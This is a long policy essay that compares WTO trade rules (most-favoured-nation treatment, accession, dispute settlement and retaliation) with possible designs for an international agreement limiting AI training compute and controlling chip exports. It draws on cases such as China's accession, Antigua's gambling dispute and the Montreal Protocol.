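A government can charge a 10% tariff on goods from one country and 20% on the same goods from another, which is the kind of discrimination a most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause prohibits. An MFN clause would add nothing to a limit on AI training, because a government's restraint in AI already benefits every country and it can't exclude any of them.

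Free riding is therefore unavoidable, and it can do more damage in AI than in trade. If C keeps its wheat tariff high, A and B still gain from their own exchange. But an outsider to an AI agreement may use the pause to catch up, and could train the model that the others agreed not to train. Only states with enough compute pose this danger, so Kenya could stay out of a training limit and do the others almost no harm.

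A small exporter gets only a small part of the benefit of a tariff cut, but a country with no frontier developers benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe as much as any other country, even though its signature hardly changes that risk. It may sign because the promise requires nothing of it, but it would probably want something in return for accepting inspectors or enforcing rules on chip resale.

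Copying Article I into a training agreement could even do harm. Equal treatment in trade extends the lowest tariff to every member, but applied to limits on compute it would extend the highest limit to every member. Suppose 20 states have a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the others let one of them carry out a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP for medical research. If each state could demand the best treatment given to any other, all 20 could carry out such a run. An AI agreement should therefore restrict each exemption to one project and state that it creates no rights for anyone else.

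### Access to chips and models

Access works differently, because a government or company can grant it to one country and refuse it to another. Article I applies to rules on exports as well as imports, so an export licence that favours some members over others breaches it unless an exception applies. The United States relies on the security exception.

Members of the Information Technology Agreement have promised not to charge tariffs on semiconductors from any WTO member, although the United States has put an extra tariff on Chinese ones. The WTO notes that most of the new tariffs introduced since 2025 have not applied to chips. But access to the most advanced chips is unequal, because governments use export licences to decide who can buy them.

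The clearest example of unequal access was the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most countries were in the middle tier, which limited each to roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could double that limit by aligning its own rules with American ones. The Trump administration abandoned the tiers four months later in favour of licences and individual deals.

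The middle tier contained the start of a conditional MFN rule, since every country in it could get the same increase for the same kind of promise. Under the individual deals, if the United Arab Emirates gets chips in return for investment and security promises, Kenya can't claim the same terms by making the same promises.

Pax Silica, an American initiative to build supply chains for chips, minerals and AI among trusted partners, also favours insiders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has similarly called for a coalition of democracies that would keep key supply chains among allies. *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, an article from the Lowy Institute in Australia, points out that nobody has settled which countries would count as democracies, and gives Turkey and India as hard cases. A club based on conduct, such as accepting inspections, would be easier to define than one based on political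 systems.

China published its own draft export controls on 16 October 2026, four days after its ambassador defended MFN treatment at the WTO. AsiaOne reported that month that the controls would cover 23 AI technologies. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public, including open-source releases, would be exempt, so China's published models would stay open to everyone, but China could decide case by case who gets the rest.

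Publishing a model's weights amounts to unconditional most-favoured-nation treatment that nobody can withdraw, since even states that reject every safety rule get the model on the same terms. Access through an API can still be conditional on accepting those rules.

*Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (Benifei, 2026), a discussion paper by a member of the European Parliament, warns that broad, open-ended export controls could provoke others to respond in kind. Supply chains would then split into blocs, and poorer countries would import AI systems without being able to adapt them. Benifei thinks a general agreement on export controls is unlikely soon, and suggests using the WTO's trade policy reviews to ask whether such controls are targeted, proportionate and limited in time.

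An AI agreement could go further with a conditional clause. Suppose A sells advanced chips to B, and B agrees to declare its data centres, admit inspectors and prevent resale. If C accepts the same duties and passes the same inspections, A must offer C the same terms. This would partly answer Pakistan's complaint that safety rules may become an excuse for denying technology, because a country could find out in advance what it had to do. An unconditional clause would be much worse, because once A had sold to B, it would have to sell to everyone, and no one would need to accept inspections.

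Goyal's objection would still apply if a few rich countries wrote the conditions to suit themselves. A would also resist a clause that gave its main rival a right to chips. The United States might accept equal treatment for most countries and insist on separate terms for China, so the rule would not cover the most important relationship, the one between those two countries.

### A critical-mass rule for compute

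The ITA's other device, a participation threshold for taking effect, looks more useful for training limits. A state could sign without the risk of restraining itself alone, because its promise would take effect only when enough others had made the same one. That might be all the assurance two rival powers needed if each would hold back as long as the other did. The threshold would help less with a state that preferred to race whatever its rival did, since that state might sign and then cheat.

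Suppose an agreement applied the same 90% threshold to the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 72% and China about 10%, so together they would need countries with another 8%. But all the countries other than China also add up to about 90%, so the agreement could start without China. China could block it alone if its true share were 11%, but not if it were 9%. Nobody can reliably measure a difference of one percentage point, so China's power to block the agreement shouldn't depend on it.

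The bigger problem is the 10% left outside. In 1997 this let some exporters free ride, but in AI it could be enough to defeat the agreement. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents. The table shows how long a single outsider would take to pass a ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it used all its chips at half speed and 16-bit precision.

| Outsider's share of world compute | H100-equivalents | Time to pass the ceiling |
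|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000,000 | 6 days |
| 1% | 200,000 | 2 months |
| 0.15% | 30,000 | 13 months |
| 0.02% | 4,000 | 8 years |

The members' combined share of the world's compute is therefore the wrong test. Members would cover 90% whether one outsider had the other 10% or 50 outsiders had 0.2% each. But the single outsider could break the ceiling within a week, while each of the 50 would need almost ten months.

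A better rule would start the agreement only when no state outside it had more than about 30,000 H100-equivalents. The United States, China and every other state with a large stock of chips would therefore have to join. Members would also have to stop outsiders from renting compute in members' data centres or pooling their own chips for a joint training run. The limit for outsiders would have to fall as better algorithms made smaller runs more dangerous.

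This rule would let any state above the limit hold up the agreement and demand concessions in return for joining. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, has been open for signature since 1996 but can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them never have. The ITA's allowance for falling "somewhat short" could be adapted as a remedy. The United States and China would both have to join before the agreement took effect, but the parties could then vote to begin without a smaller holdout and refuse to sell it chips until it joined.

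## Accession and the treatment of outsiders

Refusing to sell chips to a holdout gives it a reason to join an AI agreement, but the members would still have to decide what to ask of it in return for admission. WTO members ask a great deal of newcomers. Article XII of the WTO's founding agreement lets a government join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO", so each applicant negotiates its own terms.

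### From application to membership

*WTO Accessions*, a US government guide, describes the procedure:

1. The government writes to the WTO asking to join. The members decide by consensus whether to set up a working party, made up of the members that take an interest.
2. The applicant submits a memorandum describing its trade regime. Members send written questions, looking for laws that conflict with WTO rules, and the working party meets several times to review the answers and any new laws.
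3. Individual members negotiate with the applicant over the tariffs and services that matter to them.
4. The results go into one schedule for goods and one for services. The working party adds a report and a protocol, which contains the applicant's other promises.
5. The working party approves the package by consensus, and then the full membership does the same. The treaty allows a two-thirds vote, but members prefer consensus.
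6. The applicant ratifies the package and becomes a member 30 days later.

The bilateral talks in step 3 can only make the terms stricter. FES (2009), a German political foundation, explains that the toughest conditions any member obtains then apply to every member. If an applicant promises one member a tariff ceiling of 20% on bicycles and another member negotiates 15%, the ceiling is 15% for everyone.

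Ethiopia began the accession process in 2003. By its eighth working party meeting, in November 2026, it had signed 11 of 17 bilateral agreements, according to the WTO (2026). It also reported a review of more than 460 legal instruments (allAfrica, *Ethiopia Advances WTO Accession Negotiations At Eighth Working Party Meeting in Geneva*, 2026). Uzbekistan applied in December 1994 and resumed talks in 2020 after a 15-year pause. According to UZA's *Jahon savdo tashkilotiga a’zolik jarayoni bo‘yicha muzokaralar davom etmoqda* (2026), the country has finished bilateral talks with 33 members but received more than 150 written questions after its last working party meeting. It is still negotiating over farm support, where it wants the exemption developing countries normally get.

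These cases are slow but not unusual. Hassan and Ahmed (2024) calculate in *WTO accession and the Trade Facilitation Agreement* that the 38 governments that have joined since 1995 took about 10.5 years on average. The 22 still negotiating had already spent an average of 19.5 years, although this average includes long periods when some of them made little effort to join.

### Why the applicant makes nearly all the concessions

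In an ordinary round of trade talks, one country lowers its bicycle tariff in exchange for another lowering its wheat tariff. An applicant can't bargain this way, because the members have already bound their tariffs and most-favoured-nation treatment gives the newcomer the benefit of those bindings on the day it joins. The members therefore offer nothing new, while the applicant makes its own concessions in return for all the existing bindings. Since the members decide by consensus, any one of them can also block the accession until the applicant concedes more.

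Neumayer (2010), in *Strategic Delaying and Concessions Extraction in Accession Negotiations*, studied which members joined accession working parties between 1978 and 2005. Members were more likely to join if they depended on trade with the applicant or competed with its exports. Neumayer argues that they joined to delay the applicant or extract concessions from it. The pattern fits that explanation, but a member with a lot of trade at stake would also have innocent reasons to join. Applicants with more valuable markets do have to concede more, and middle-income countries tend to get the strictest terms.

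*The Role of MFN in WTO Accession* (Bond, Ching and Lai, 2003), however, models two members of similar size that bargain in turn with a third country that wants to join. The applicant gains more than either member, and most-favoured-nation treatment increases its gain. This is still compatible with one-sided concessions, because a country's own tariff cuts can benefit its consumers. The model has only two members, so it leaves out most of the delay that real applicants face.

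Some applicants want the obligations for their own sake. Ethiopia's trade minister, Yasmin Wohabrebbi, told the working party that membership would be a "legally binding anchor for our reforms" and guard against their reversal. This is the commitment theory of trade agreements. Hassan and Ahmed also cite WTO research in which economies that made more commitments on joining got a 1.5% boost to their annual growth. But governments keen to reform might have grown faster anyway.

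Non-members' share of world trade has also shrunk. WTO members accounted for 87% of world trade in 1995 and account for more than 98% now, according to the WTO (2025).

### China's terms of entry

China was one of GATT's original parties, but the Nationalist government withdrew in 1950, after fleeing to Taiwan. On 10 July 1986 the government in Beijing asked to resume China's place. The WTO's *Report of the Working Party* records that members set up a working party the following March and that China applied to the new WTO in December 1995. Ministers approved its terms on 10 November 2001 (WTO, *Accession of the People's Republic of China*, 2001), and China became a member a month later, more than 15 years after its first request.

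Besides cutting its tariffs, China accepted obligations that other members don't have, which lawyers call "WTO-plus". Some concerned the way it governed itself, such as publishing its trade rules and letting courts review official decisions. Others gave its trading partners extra rights against it:

| Subject | Usual rule | Rule for China |
|---|---|---|
| Dumping (exporting at less than the home price) | Importing country normally uses prices in the exporter's home market | Importing country could use other prices unless Chinese producers showed that market conditions prevailed in their industry |
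| Sudden surges of imports | Temporary limits on imports from all sources, after proof of serious injury | Limits on Chinese goods alone, with an easier test, for 12 years |
| Farm support exempt from the limits | Up to 10% of the value of production for developing countries | Up to 8.5% |
| Reviews | Regular trade policy reviews | An extra review every year for eight years, and a final one in year 10 |

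The dumping rule in China's accession protocol (WTO, 2001) could make a large difference to the duties on Chinese goods. Suppose a Chinese factory charges $80 for a bicycle both at home and abroad. Under the usual rule, this isn't dumping. If the importing country instead compares the export price with the $110 price of a similar bicycle made elsewhere, it finds a dumping margin of $30 and can add a duty of up to that amount. The clause allowing this comparison expired 15 years after China joined, and members have since argued about whether they must now use Chinese prices.

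The United States used the rule on import surges in 2009, when it put extra tariffs on Chinese tyres. China brought a case against the tariffs and lost. Charnovitz and Hoekman (2013) point out that this was the first dispute in which a government successfully defended itself with an accession protocol, and the first that China lost as the complainant.

The special reviews had less effect. When one committee was preparing for its review, the chairman noted that the protocol set out no procedures for it, according to minutes published by the WTO. The protocol also set no penalty for a bad review.

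### The argument over whether they worked

The US Trade Representative now thinks the United States was wrong to support these terms, because China's economy is still largely state-led (Inside U.S. Trade's *USTR says U.S. ‘erred’ in supporting China’s WTO entry, blasts Beijing*). A senior US trade official renewed the criticism in October 2026, accusing Beijing of targeting entire industrial sectors for global dominance (The Star's *US criticises China’s WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints*, 2026).

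In November a commission that advises the US Congress on China said years of engagement and pressure had failed to change Beijing's approach. *Shanghai signs deals, Washington signs sanctions* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, replied that China's imports had grown by 23.6% in the first ten months of the year, faster than its exports. That figure is evidence of a growing market, but it doesn't address the complaint about state control. China also publishes its own reports on American violations. In the 2025 edition, it told the United States to abandon its "reciprocal tariffs", according to China Daily.

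The WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, takes a much more favourable view. At an event in Geneva on 25 November marking the 25th anniversary of China's accession, she said China had set an example for other developing members (Jiao 2026, *中国加入世贸组织25周年高级别对话会在日内瓦举行*). China's mission hosted the event, so praise was to be expected, but a former EU ambassador who had worked on the entry talks said there that China should take on more responsibility.

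Much of this disagreement is about which promises to count. Bown and colleagues found that China cut its tariffs by more than reciprocity required. Importers could see whether China kept its tariff promises, but it was harder to check how officials treated state-owned companies. The members also lost most of their leverage once China joined, since they could no longer threaten to keep it out.

An AI agreement would face the same difficulty with promises about what developers do inside their own buildings. Members should therefore insist that an applicant open its data centres to inspectors before it joins, and should deliver some of the benefits gradually so that they still have something to withhold once it has joined.

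### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether a country's regulators enforce agreed minimum standards on AI developers. It would certify countries rather than companies or models. National regulators would deal with the companies, which is meant to keep foreign inspectors away from developers' secrets. Similar bodies already oversee aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

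Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to those countries. After some lead time, a country might have to write both bans into its own law to keep its certificate.

This last condition matters because sanctions usually suffer from free riding. Suppose A, B and C are certified and D isn't. A's companies would like to buy D's cheap AI services, and A could quietly let them while B and C enforced the ban. If it did, the scheme would strip A of its own certificate and its access to B and C. Trager and colleagues point out that countries would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, which reverses the usual problem.

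The threat would be less convincing against a very large country. If A were the United States, B and C might lose more than A by cutting it off, so they would be tempted to overlook its violations. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep its certificate while its military trained a dangerous model.

### What the Montreal Protocol could and couldn't ban

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is the best precedent for this kind of exclusion. From 1990 its parties had to stop importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting to them. They later banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that hadn't joined could avoid the bans by showing that it followed the treaty's rules, so the bans depended more on a country's conduct than on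 its membership.

The negotiators also considered a ban on products made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them. In 1993 the parties decided that this wasn't feasible. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't test whether a circuit board was cleaned with them, because no trace remains.

Most goods that depend on AI are like the circuit board. An officer can't tell whether the designer of a bicycle used a model from an uncertified country, and the designer may not know either. A ban on AI services would be easier to enforce, because officials could trace sales through the seller's customers and bills. A ban on chip exports would be easier still, because chips are physical goods, though officials would have to keep track of them after the sale. So the refusal to sell inputs is the part of Trager and colleagues' scheme that most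 resembles the successful Montreal rules. Whether trade law allows such bans is a separate question.

Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, partly because of the trade bans, but also because chemical companies developed substitutes and rich countries paid for poorer ones to switch. China and India had their own CFC factories and large home markets, so the bans gave them little reason to join, and they refused to do so without funding. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund of $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

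### Reserving chips for members

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits and, later, security features built into the chips. Belfield expects institutions like this to take years or decades to build, but existing export controls provide the first step.

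The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It has a similar rule but treats chips and chipmaking machines differently. Parties could usually buy chips from each other, but there would be no presumption that sales of the machines would be approved. A chip is useful for only a few years, so a state that left the treaty with only a stock of chips would soon fall behind, whereas a factory can produce chips for much longer. The drafters worry that a state might join, build up a chip industry with members' help and then leave.

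Outsiders could still rent computing in members' data centres, where inspectors would watch how they used it. The notes to the draft suggest banning this too if necessary, along with API access to models. Outsiders who can rent all the computing they need have little reason to join, but restricting rentals gives them more reason to build their own chips.

According to the notes, members would also benefit from being able to make and own chips without a "protective response" from other states. A government outside the treaty would hear that more as a threat than an offer. Scher and colleagues put more weight on rewards, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but would allow economic sanctions where rewards weren't enough.

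### A state that can make its own chips

The cost of exclusion depends on whether the excluded state can make its own chips, and at what price. A state with no chip factories can't replace the chips it is denied. Suppose D does have factories, and wants the computing power of 100,000 H100s a year. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or roughly $30,000 each. If D's factories can supply the same computing power for $60,000 per H100, exclusion costs D $3 billion a year. If membership would cost it $2 billion a year in delayed products and inspections, D should join. But if its factories' price falls to $40,000, exclusion costs only $1 billion a year, and D is better off outside.

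Exclusion could also speed up that improvement by guaranteeing D's chipmakers every customer in the country. Jensen Huang makes this objection to American export controls. But those controls also cover chipmaking machines, which makes it much harder for new factories to catch up.

China matters most here. It already makes AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers supplied about a third of its computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Without the smuggled chips it would still have had about 1.3 million, which could pass State X's ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine days running at half their peak speed. A ban on new sales would therefore not stop a forbidden training run in the next few years. It might keep China further behind the United States, but that is a different goal from getting China to accept a limit.

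Exclusion would work far better with China inside the agreement. The members would then include almost every producer of advanced chips, leaving outsiders with no other supplier. This is one reason the American–Chinese coalition that Scher and colleagues propose makes sense. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but didn't enforce the agreement globally, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. A chip ban could lengthen that delay considerably.

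### Terms that latecomers might accept

Developing countries have reason to dislike all these schemes. A country like Kenya has too few chips to endanger anyone, yet it might have to set up an AI regulator before it could buy more. Small administrations struggle with such demands. The least developed countries that joined the WTO took almost 13 years on average, longer than other entrants. Hassan and Ahmed attribute this partly to a shortage of experienced trade negotiators and the difficulty of keeping a negotiating team together for so long.

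Trager and colleagues reply that taking part could require little of governments. Their organisation could monitor companies directly for governments that asked it to, and it or a separate body would share safe AI technology. Belfield's agency would also have to promote access to AI and share its benefits. These promises would be more persuasive with specific amounts and dates. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures, shows how to do this. Each developing country sorts its obligations into those it already meets, those it needs more time for and those it needs help with. It doesn't have to meet the last set until it has received the help. Kenya could similarly agree to register its large data centres once the other members had paid for the registry.

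Proposals differ on who would write the rules. The executive council that Scher and colleagues propose would start with only the United States and China, though it could add others. Trager and colleagues want both frontier and non-frontier states on their organisation's board from the start. They accept, however, that a small group may have to begin alone, and that group would presumably write the first standards without the countries that joined later.

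India's history with the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how a large country might react to unequal terms. The treaty allows only the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them. India considered this unfair, never joined and built its own weapons. In 2008, under pressure from the United States, the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their ban on sales to countries without full inspections. An AI agreement that let its founders train larger models than anyone else would invite the same objection, and India might expect the suppliers to give in again. Applying the same limit on model size to old and new members would be easier to defend.

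WTO applicants accept terms that others wrote because membership gives them access to almost the whole world market. An AI agreement would offer less to most countries, which need access to good models more than they need chips of their own. If they could keep using those models through an API, many would lose little by staying out. Members could tolerate the absence of countries with little computing power, as long as nobody uses those countries to resell chips or hide a data centre.

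WTO members can make applicants wait because delay mostly hurts the applicant. Under an AI agreement, an outsider with a large stock of chips would endanger the members for as long as it stayed out, so ten years of negotiation would be far too long. The agreement should instead have one published list of duties and admit any state that passes an inspection, without bilateral talks or a veto for any single member.

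The few outsiders with many chips could still demand payment, as China and India did over CFCs. Paying them may be better than letting them continue, but it could encourage other states to buy chips so they would be paid to stop too. Members could limit this by basing any payment on the chips a state owned before the talks began.

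## Dispute settlement and retaliation

A state could pass the inspections for joining an AI agreement and still break its promises later. WTO members can't retaliate against a breach until they have won a complaint. Members have often filed complaints. *Informing WTO Reform* (Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste, 2020) counts 623 disputes between pairs of members from 1995 to mid-2020, compared with 178 disputes that the International Court of Justice had dealt with since 1947.

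### From complaint to retaliation

A complaint starts with consultations, in which the two governments try to settle the matter themselves. Brazil and the United States held theirs on 25 September 2026, over extra American tariffs of 25% and 12.5% on Brazilian goods. The talks failed, so Brazil asked for a panel on 24 November, and the United States objected (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The government facing a complaint can block the first request for a panel but not the second, so Brazil can get a panel by asking again.

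A panel of three people, almost always from countries outside the dispute, establishes the facts and decides whether the respondent has broken the rules. While the Appellate Body was working, either side could then appeal to it on points of law. A government that loses gets a "reasonable period of time" to comply. If the two sides disagree about whether it has done so, a second panel decides. If the loser has not complied, the winner can ask to suspend concessions, usually by raising its tariffs on the loser's goods. If the loser objects to the amount, arbitrators set it.

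Under GATT, a government could block a ruling against itself, because rulings needed every member's consent. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The WTO also has deadlines, which the United States had asked for, but the average case misses most of them. The table uses averages from Hoekman and colleagues and dates from the Taiwan WTO Center's *United States — Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*.

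| Stage | Time in the rules | Average, 1995–2020 | Antigua's gambling case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 2 months | 5.4 months | Began March 2003 |
| Panel | Up to 9 months | 17.1 months | Report in November 2004 |
| Appeal | 2–3 months | 4.3 months | Ruling in April 2005 |
| Time to comply | Up to 15 months, as a guideline | 9.7 months if agreed, 11.5 if arbitrated | Ended April 2006 |
| Second panel on compliance | 3 months | 13.2 months | Report in March 2007 |

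Appealing the second panel's ruling adds 5.4 months on average. A case that goes through every stage therefore takes almost five years. Antigua's took about that long, since the arbitrators didn't set the amount of retaliation until December 2007.

The process has also become slower. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that supports free trade, found that the WTO's first ten panels took between 226 and 455 days, while ten more recent ones took between 365 and 1,117. It suggests this is because governments now make more claims in each case and earlier rulings have made the law more complicated. Most panellists also have full-time jobs. As a result, a government can break the rules for three years or more before it has to act.

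### How Antigua's $3.4 billion became $21 million

Antigua won its case, but on narrow grounds. The Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict online gambling to protect public morals, but objected that American law seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races but not foreign ones. The United States missed the deadline for fixing this (Lumsden 2018, *Blowing on the Dice*). In June 2007, Antigua asked for permission to withdraw benefits worth $3.443 billion a year.

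Retaliation has to be "equivalent" to the harm. In the WTO's *United States* (2007), the arbitrators accept that retaliation should induce the loser to comply, but add that this doesn't justify going beyond the harm. They measure the harm by estimating how much more the winner would have sold if the loser had complied. The United States put the harm to Antigua at no more than $500,000 a year. It also pointed out, in the USTR's *United States* (2007), that Antigua's claim was nearly four times the size of Antigua's economy.

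Much of the gap came from different assumptions about what the United States would have done to comply. Antigua assumed that it would open its entire online gambling market. Two of the three arbitrators assumed that it would open only betting on horse races, because that would have been enough to satisfy the ruling. They also allowed for competition from other countries. Their estimate was $21 million a year, which was 42 times the American figure but only 0.6% of Antigua's. Research cited by Hoekman and colleagues finds that arbitrators usually choose a figure between the two sides' estimates, which gives both sides a reason to exaggerate.

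Retaliating with higher tariffs on American goods would have raised prices for Antiguans and barely affected the United States, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights instead. InformationWeek's *Antigua Wins Another Round in Online Gambling Fight With U.S* reports that Antigua could sell up to $21 million worth of American music, software and similar products a year without copyright protection.

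Even this threat didn't produce a settlement. In 2017 Antigua put its total losses at more than $200 million and complained that the United States had offered less than $2 million, according to IP-Watch (2017). The USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* still lists the case as pending.

Antigua also had no claim for its losses during the years of litigation, because WTO remedies normally don't cover past harm. Suppose country A's illegal tariff costs country B $50 million a year, and B wins the right to retaliate after four years. If A drops the tariff the day before B wins that right, A owes nothing for the $200 million B has lost. Ecuador won a case against the European Union over bananas and got permission to retaliate, but the EU kept its policy for some twenty years, until 2011, and never compensated Ecuador for the lost sales.

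### Whether members must obey or may pay

Most complainants fare better than Antigua and Ecuador did. The WTO says that members comply with about 90% of rulings, and that governments settle more than half of all disputes without a panel. This is a good record for international law, but the figures date from before the Appellate Body stopped working, and they count compliance as a success even when it takes several years. Governments also choose their cases carefully, and complainants win roughly two-thirds of their claims.

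Lawyers and economists disagree about what the system requires of the other 10%. Under the rules, the losing government has to comply with the ruling. Retaliation is temporary and doesn't cancel that obligation, and the government has to keep reporting on its progress. In November 2026 the United States was still filing reports on a steel case it lost to Japan in 2001. In practice, as Hoekman and colleagues point out, a government can keep breaking a rule for as long as it is willing to tolerate the retaliation.

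The economic argument for letting governments pay to break a rule is that both sides can gain. Suppose an illegal tariff is worth $80 million a year to country A and costs country B $50 million. If A keeps the tariff and pays B $60 million, both are better off than if A had obeyed. But WTO retaliation gives B no money, only permission to raise its own tariffs, which may hurt B's consumers as well as A's exporters.

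Letting states breach their obligations in exchange for compensation would be a much worse rule for AI than for trade. A government that thought a prohibited model would help it win the AI race might agree to almost any compensation, and the breach would also endanger many states that received none. An AI agreement should therefore require compliance. The WTO principle that retaliation must be equivalent to the harm caused by a breach is still useful, because it stops a small breach from turning into an unlimited trade war, but an AI agreement would need to measure equivalence differently.

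### An Appellate Body with no members

The Appellate Body should have seven members, who serve four-year terms. Each appointment requires consensus, so any government can block it. Shaw (2026), in *Advancing America's Interests at the World Trade Organization's 14th Ministerial Conference*, dates the American campaign to 2016, when the Obama administration began to block reappointments. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a case.

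Shaw, who argued cases for the United States at the WTO and later worked in the Trump White House, thinks the Appellate Body's judges exceeded their mandate and took away tools the United States used against unfair trade. At the November 2026 meeting, the United States said that the Appellate Body had created new rights and obligations, and referred back to a list of 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It has also complained that the Appellate Body missed deadlines. Hoekman and colleagues note that panels have missed their own deadlines by more, which the United States hasn't stressed.

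A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that can't hear the appeal. The United States did this in 2026 after a panel ruled on a Chinese complaint about clean-energy tax credits. The WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* records China's disappointment. Losing governments have in effect regained the veto they had under the GATT, so Brazil could win its case against the American tariffs and still get no right to retaliate.

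In 2020 the EU, China and 20 other members agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between participants. More members have joined since, but the United States hasn't. The later stages still work when the losing party doesn't appeal. In 2026 Indonesia asked to retaliate against the EU, and the EU objected, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026).

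Reform of dispute settlement is a long way off. Kanth reports that talks had been stalled for two years when the chair called a meeting in June 2026 to restart them. In September members agreed that they needed to relearn the system's history, and in October the United States objected to the chair's summary of what members had said, according to Trade β Blog. One idea under discussion is to make panel rulings final, which would prevent empty appeals. In November Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies, and the United States refused again.

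### Six months over a compute cap

A hypothetical case shows how this procedure would apply to AI. State X, whose schedule limits training runs to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, lets a developer spend six months on a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the limit. The run would need about 256,000 H100s operating at half their peak speed. Two months into the run, State Y becomes suspicious and complains.

At the WTO's average pace, consultations and a panel would take 22.5 months, and the ruling would arrive a year and a half after the training run ended. Even if everyone met the deadlines, it would arrive seven months after the run ended. State X could then say that it had already stopped training. If remedies applied only to future conduct, State X would have complied and could keep the model.

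An AI agreement would need remedies for past breaches. It could order a state to delete a model trained in violation of the agreement, but inspectors could never be sure that they had found every copy. They could more easily check whether the state had handed over some of its chips or reduced its later training.

The harm would also be very hard to value, because most of it would be a higher risk of catastrophe rather than lost sales. Suppose State X says that the run added 0.1% to the chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, while State Y says that it added 1% to the chance of one costing $100 trillion. The harm is then either $10 billion or $1 trillion, and arbitrators would have little basis for choosing between them. Antigua and the United States could base their estimates on gambling revenues, but their figures still differed by a factor of almost 7,000.

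The two sides would also argue about what State X should have done instead. State X might compare its run with the largest run its ceiling allowed. State Y might reply that the developer wouldn't have built the model at all without the extra compute. The same kind of disagreement greatly reduced Antigua's claim.

Equivalence may also fail to deter a state that might escape detection. If a model that violates the agreement is worth $10 billion to State X and the chance of getting caught is 40%, State X comes out ahead on average unless the penalty is more than $25 billion. Illegal tariffs rarely raise this problem because importers have to pay them and therefore know about them.

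### Proving a breach without giving away secrets

To prove its case fully, State Y would want State X's training code, its records of chip use and perhaps the model itself. State X would object, with some justification, that handing these over would help a rival copy its best work. State Y may have secrets to protect too, if its suspicions came from spies or satellites.

The published draft AI agreements differ on who should see the information collected under them. In the earlier draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an international agency would keep reports on training runs confidential, but if it found a violation, it would give every party enough information to judge whether one had occurred. Under the later draft, by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would pass everything it received to both the American and Chinese governments. That would help the two governments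 trust the findings, but each would be giving its main rival data about its own developers.

It would be better to ask inspectors a narrow question, such as whether one site did a single run above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and to publish only the answer. Electricity records would partly support that answer without revealing code, since 256,000 H100s would draw about 360 megawatts. Inspectors would still have to examine logs on site to confirm that the chips were training a model.

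Under both drafts, the accused state and its accuser must each approve the inspectors, so either could cause delay by rejecting every name. At the WTO, if governments can't agree on panellists within 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to appoint them. The Director-General has appointed about 70% of panellists. An AI agreement could allow the same request after a day or two.

The burden of proof may matter even more. WTO arbitrators presume that governments keep their promises, so a complainant has to prove a breach. The draft AI agreements often reverse this presumption. If inspectors can't tell whether chips are doing forbidden work, the operator has to switch the chips off until inspectors can tell. Scher and colleagues would also consider building in a way to disable chips remotely. These rules would remove much of the benefit of stalling, but a government would have to accept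 that foreigners could shut down computers its hospitals or banks relied on. The rules would also do nothing about chips that inspectors didn't know existed.

### Answering a breach with more training

A literal copy of WTO retaliation would let State Y withdraw an equivalent promise by exceeding its own cap by 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This would punish State X to some extent by removing its lead, but there would now be two forbidden models. If each run carried an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would rise to almost 2%, and Kenya would share that risk without having broken any promise. Tariff retaliation also wastes money, but the damage is mostly limited to the two countries, and they can reverse it.

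Both governments would know that State Y might resume training anyway, and this may deter State X. Resuming training is still a poor choice for an authorised penalty, especially if the two governments fear catastrophe more than losing the race.

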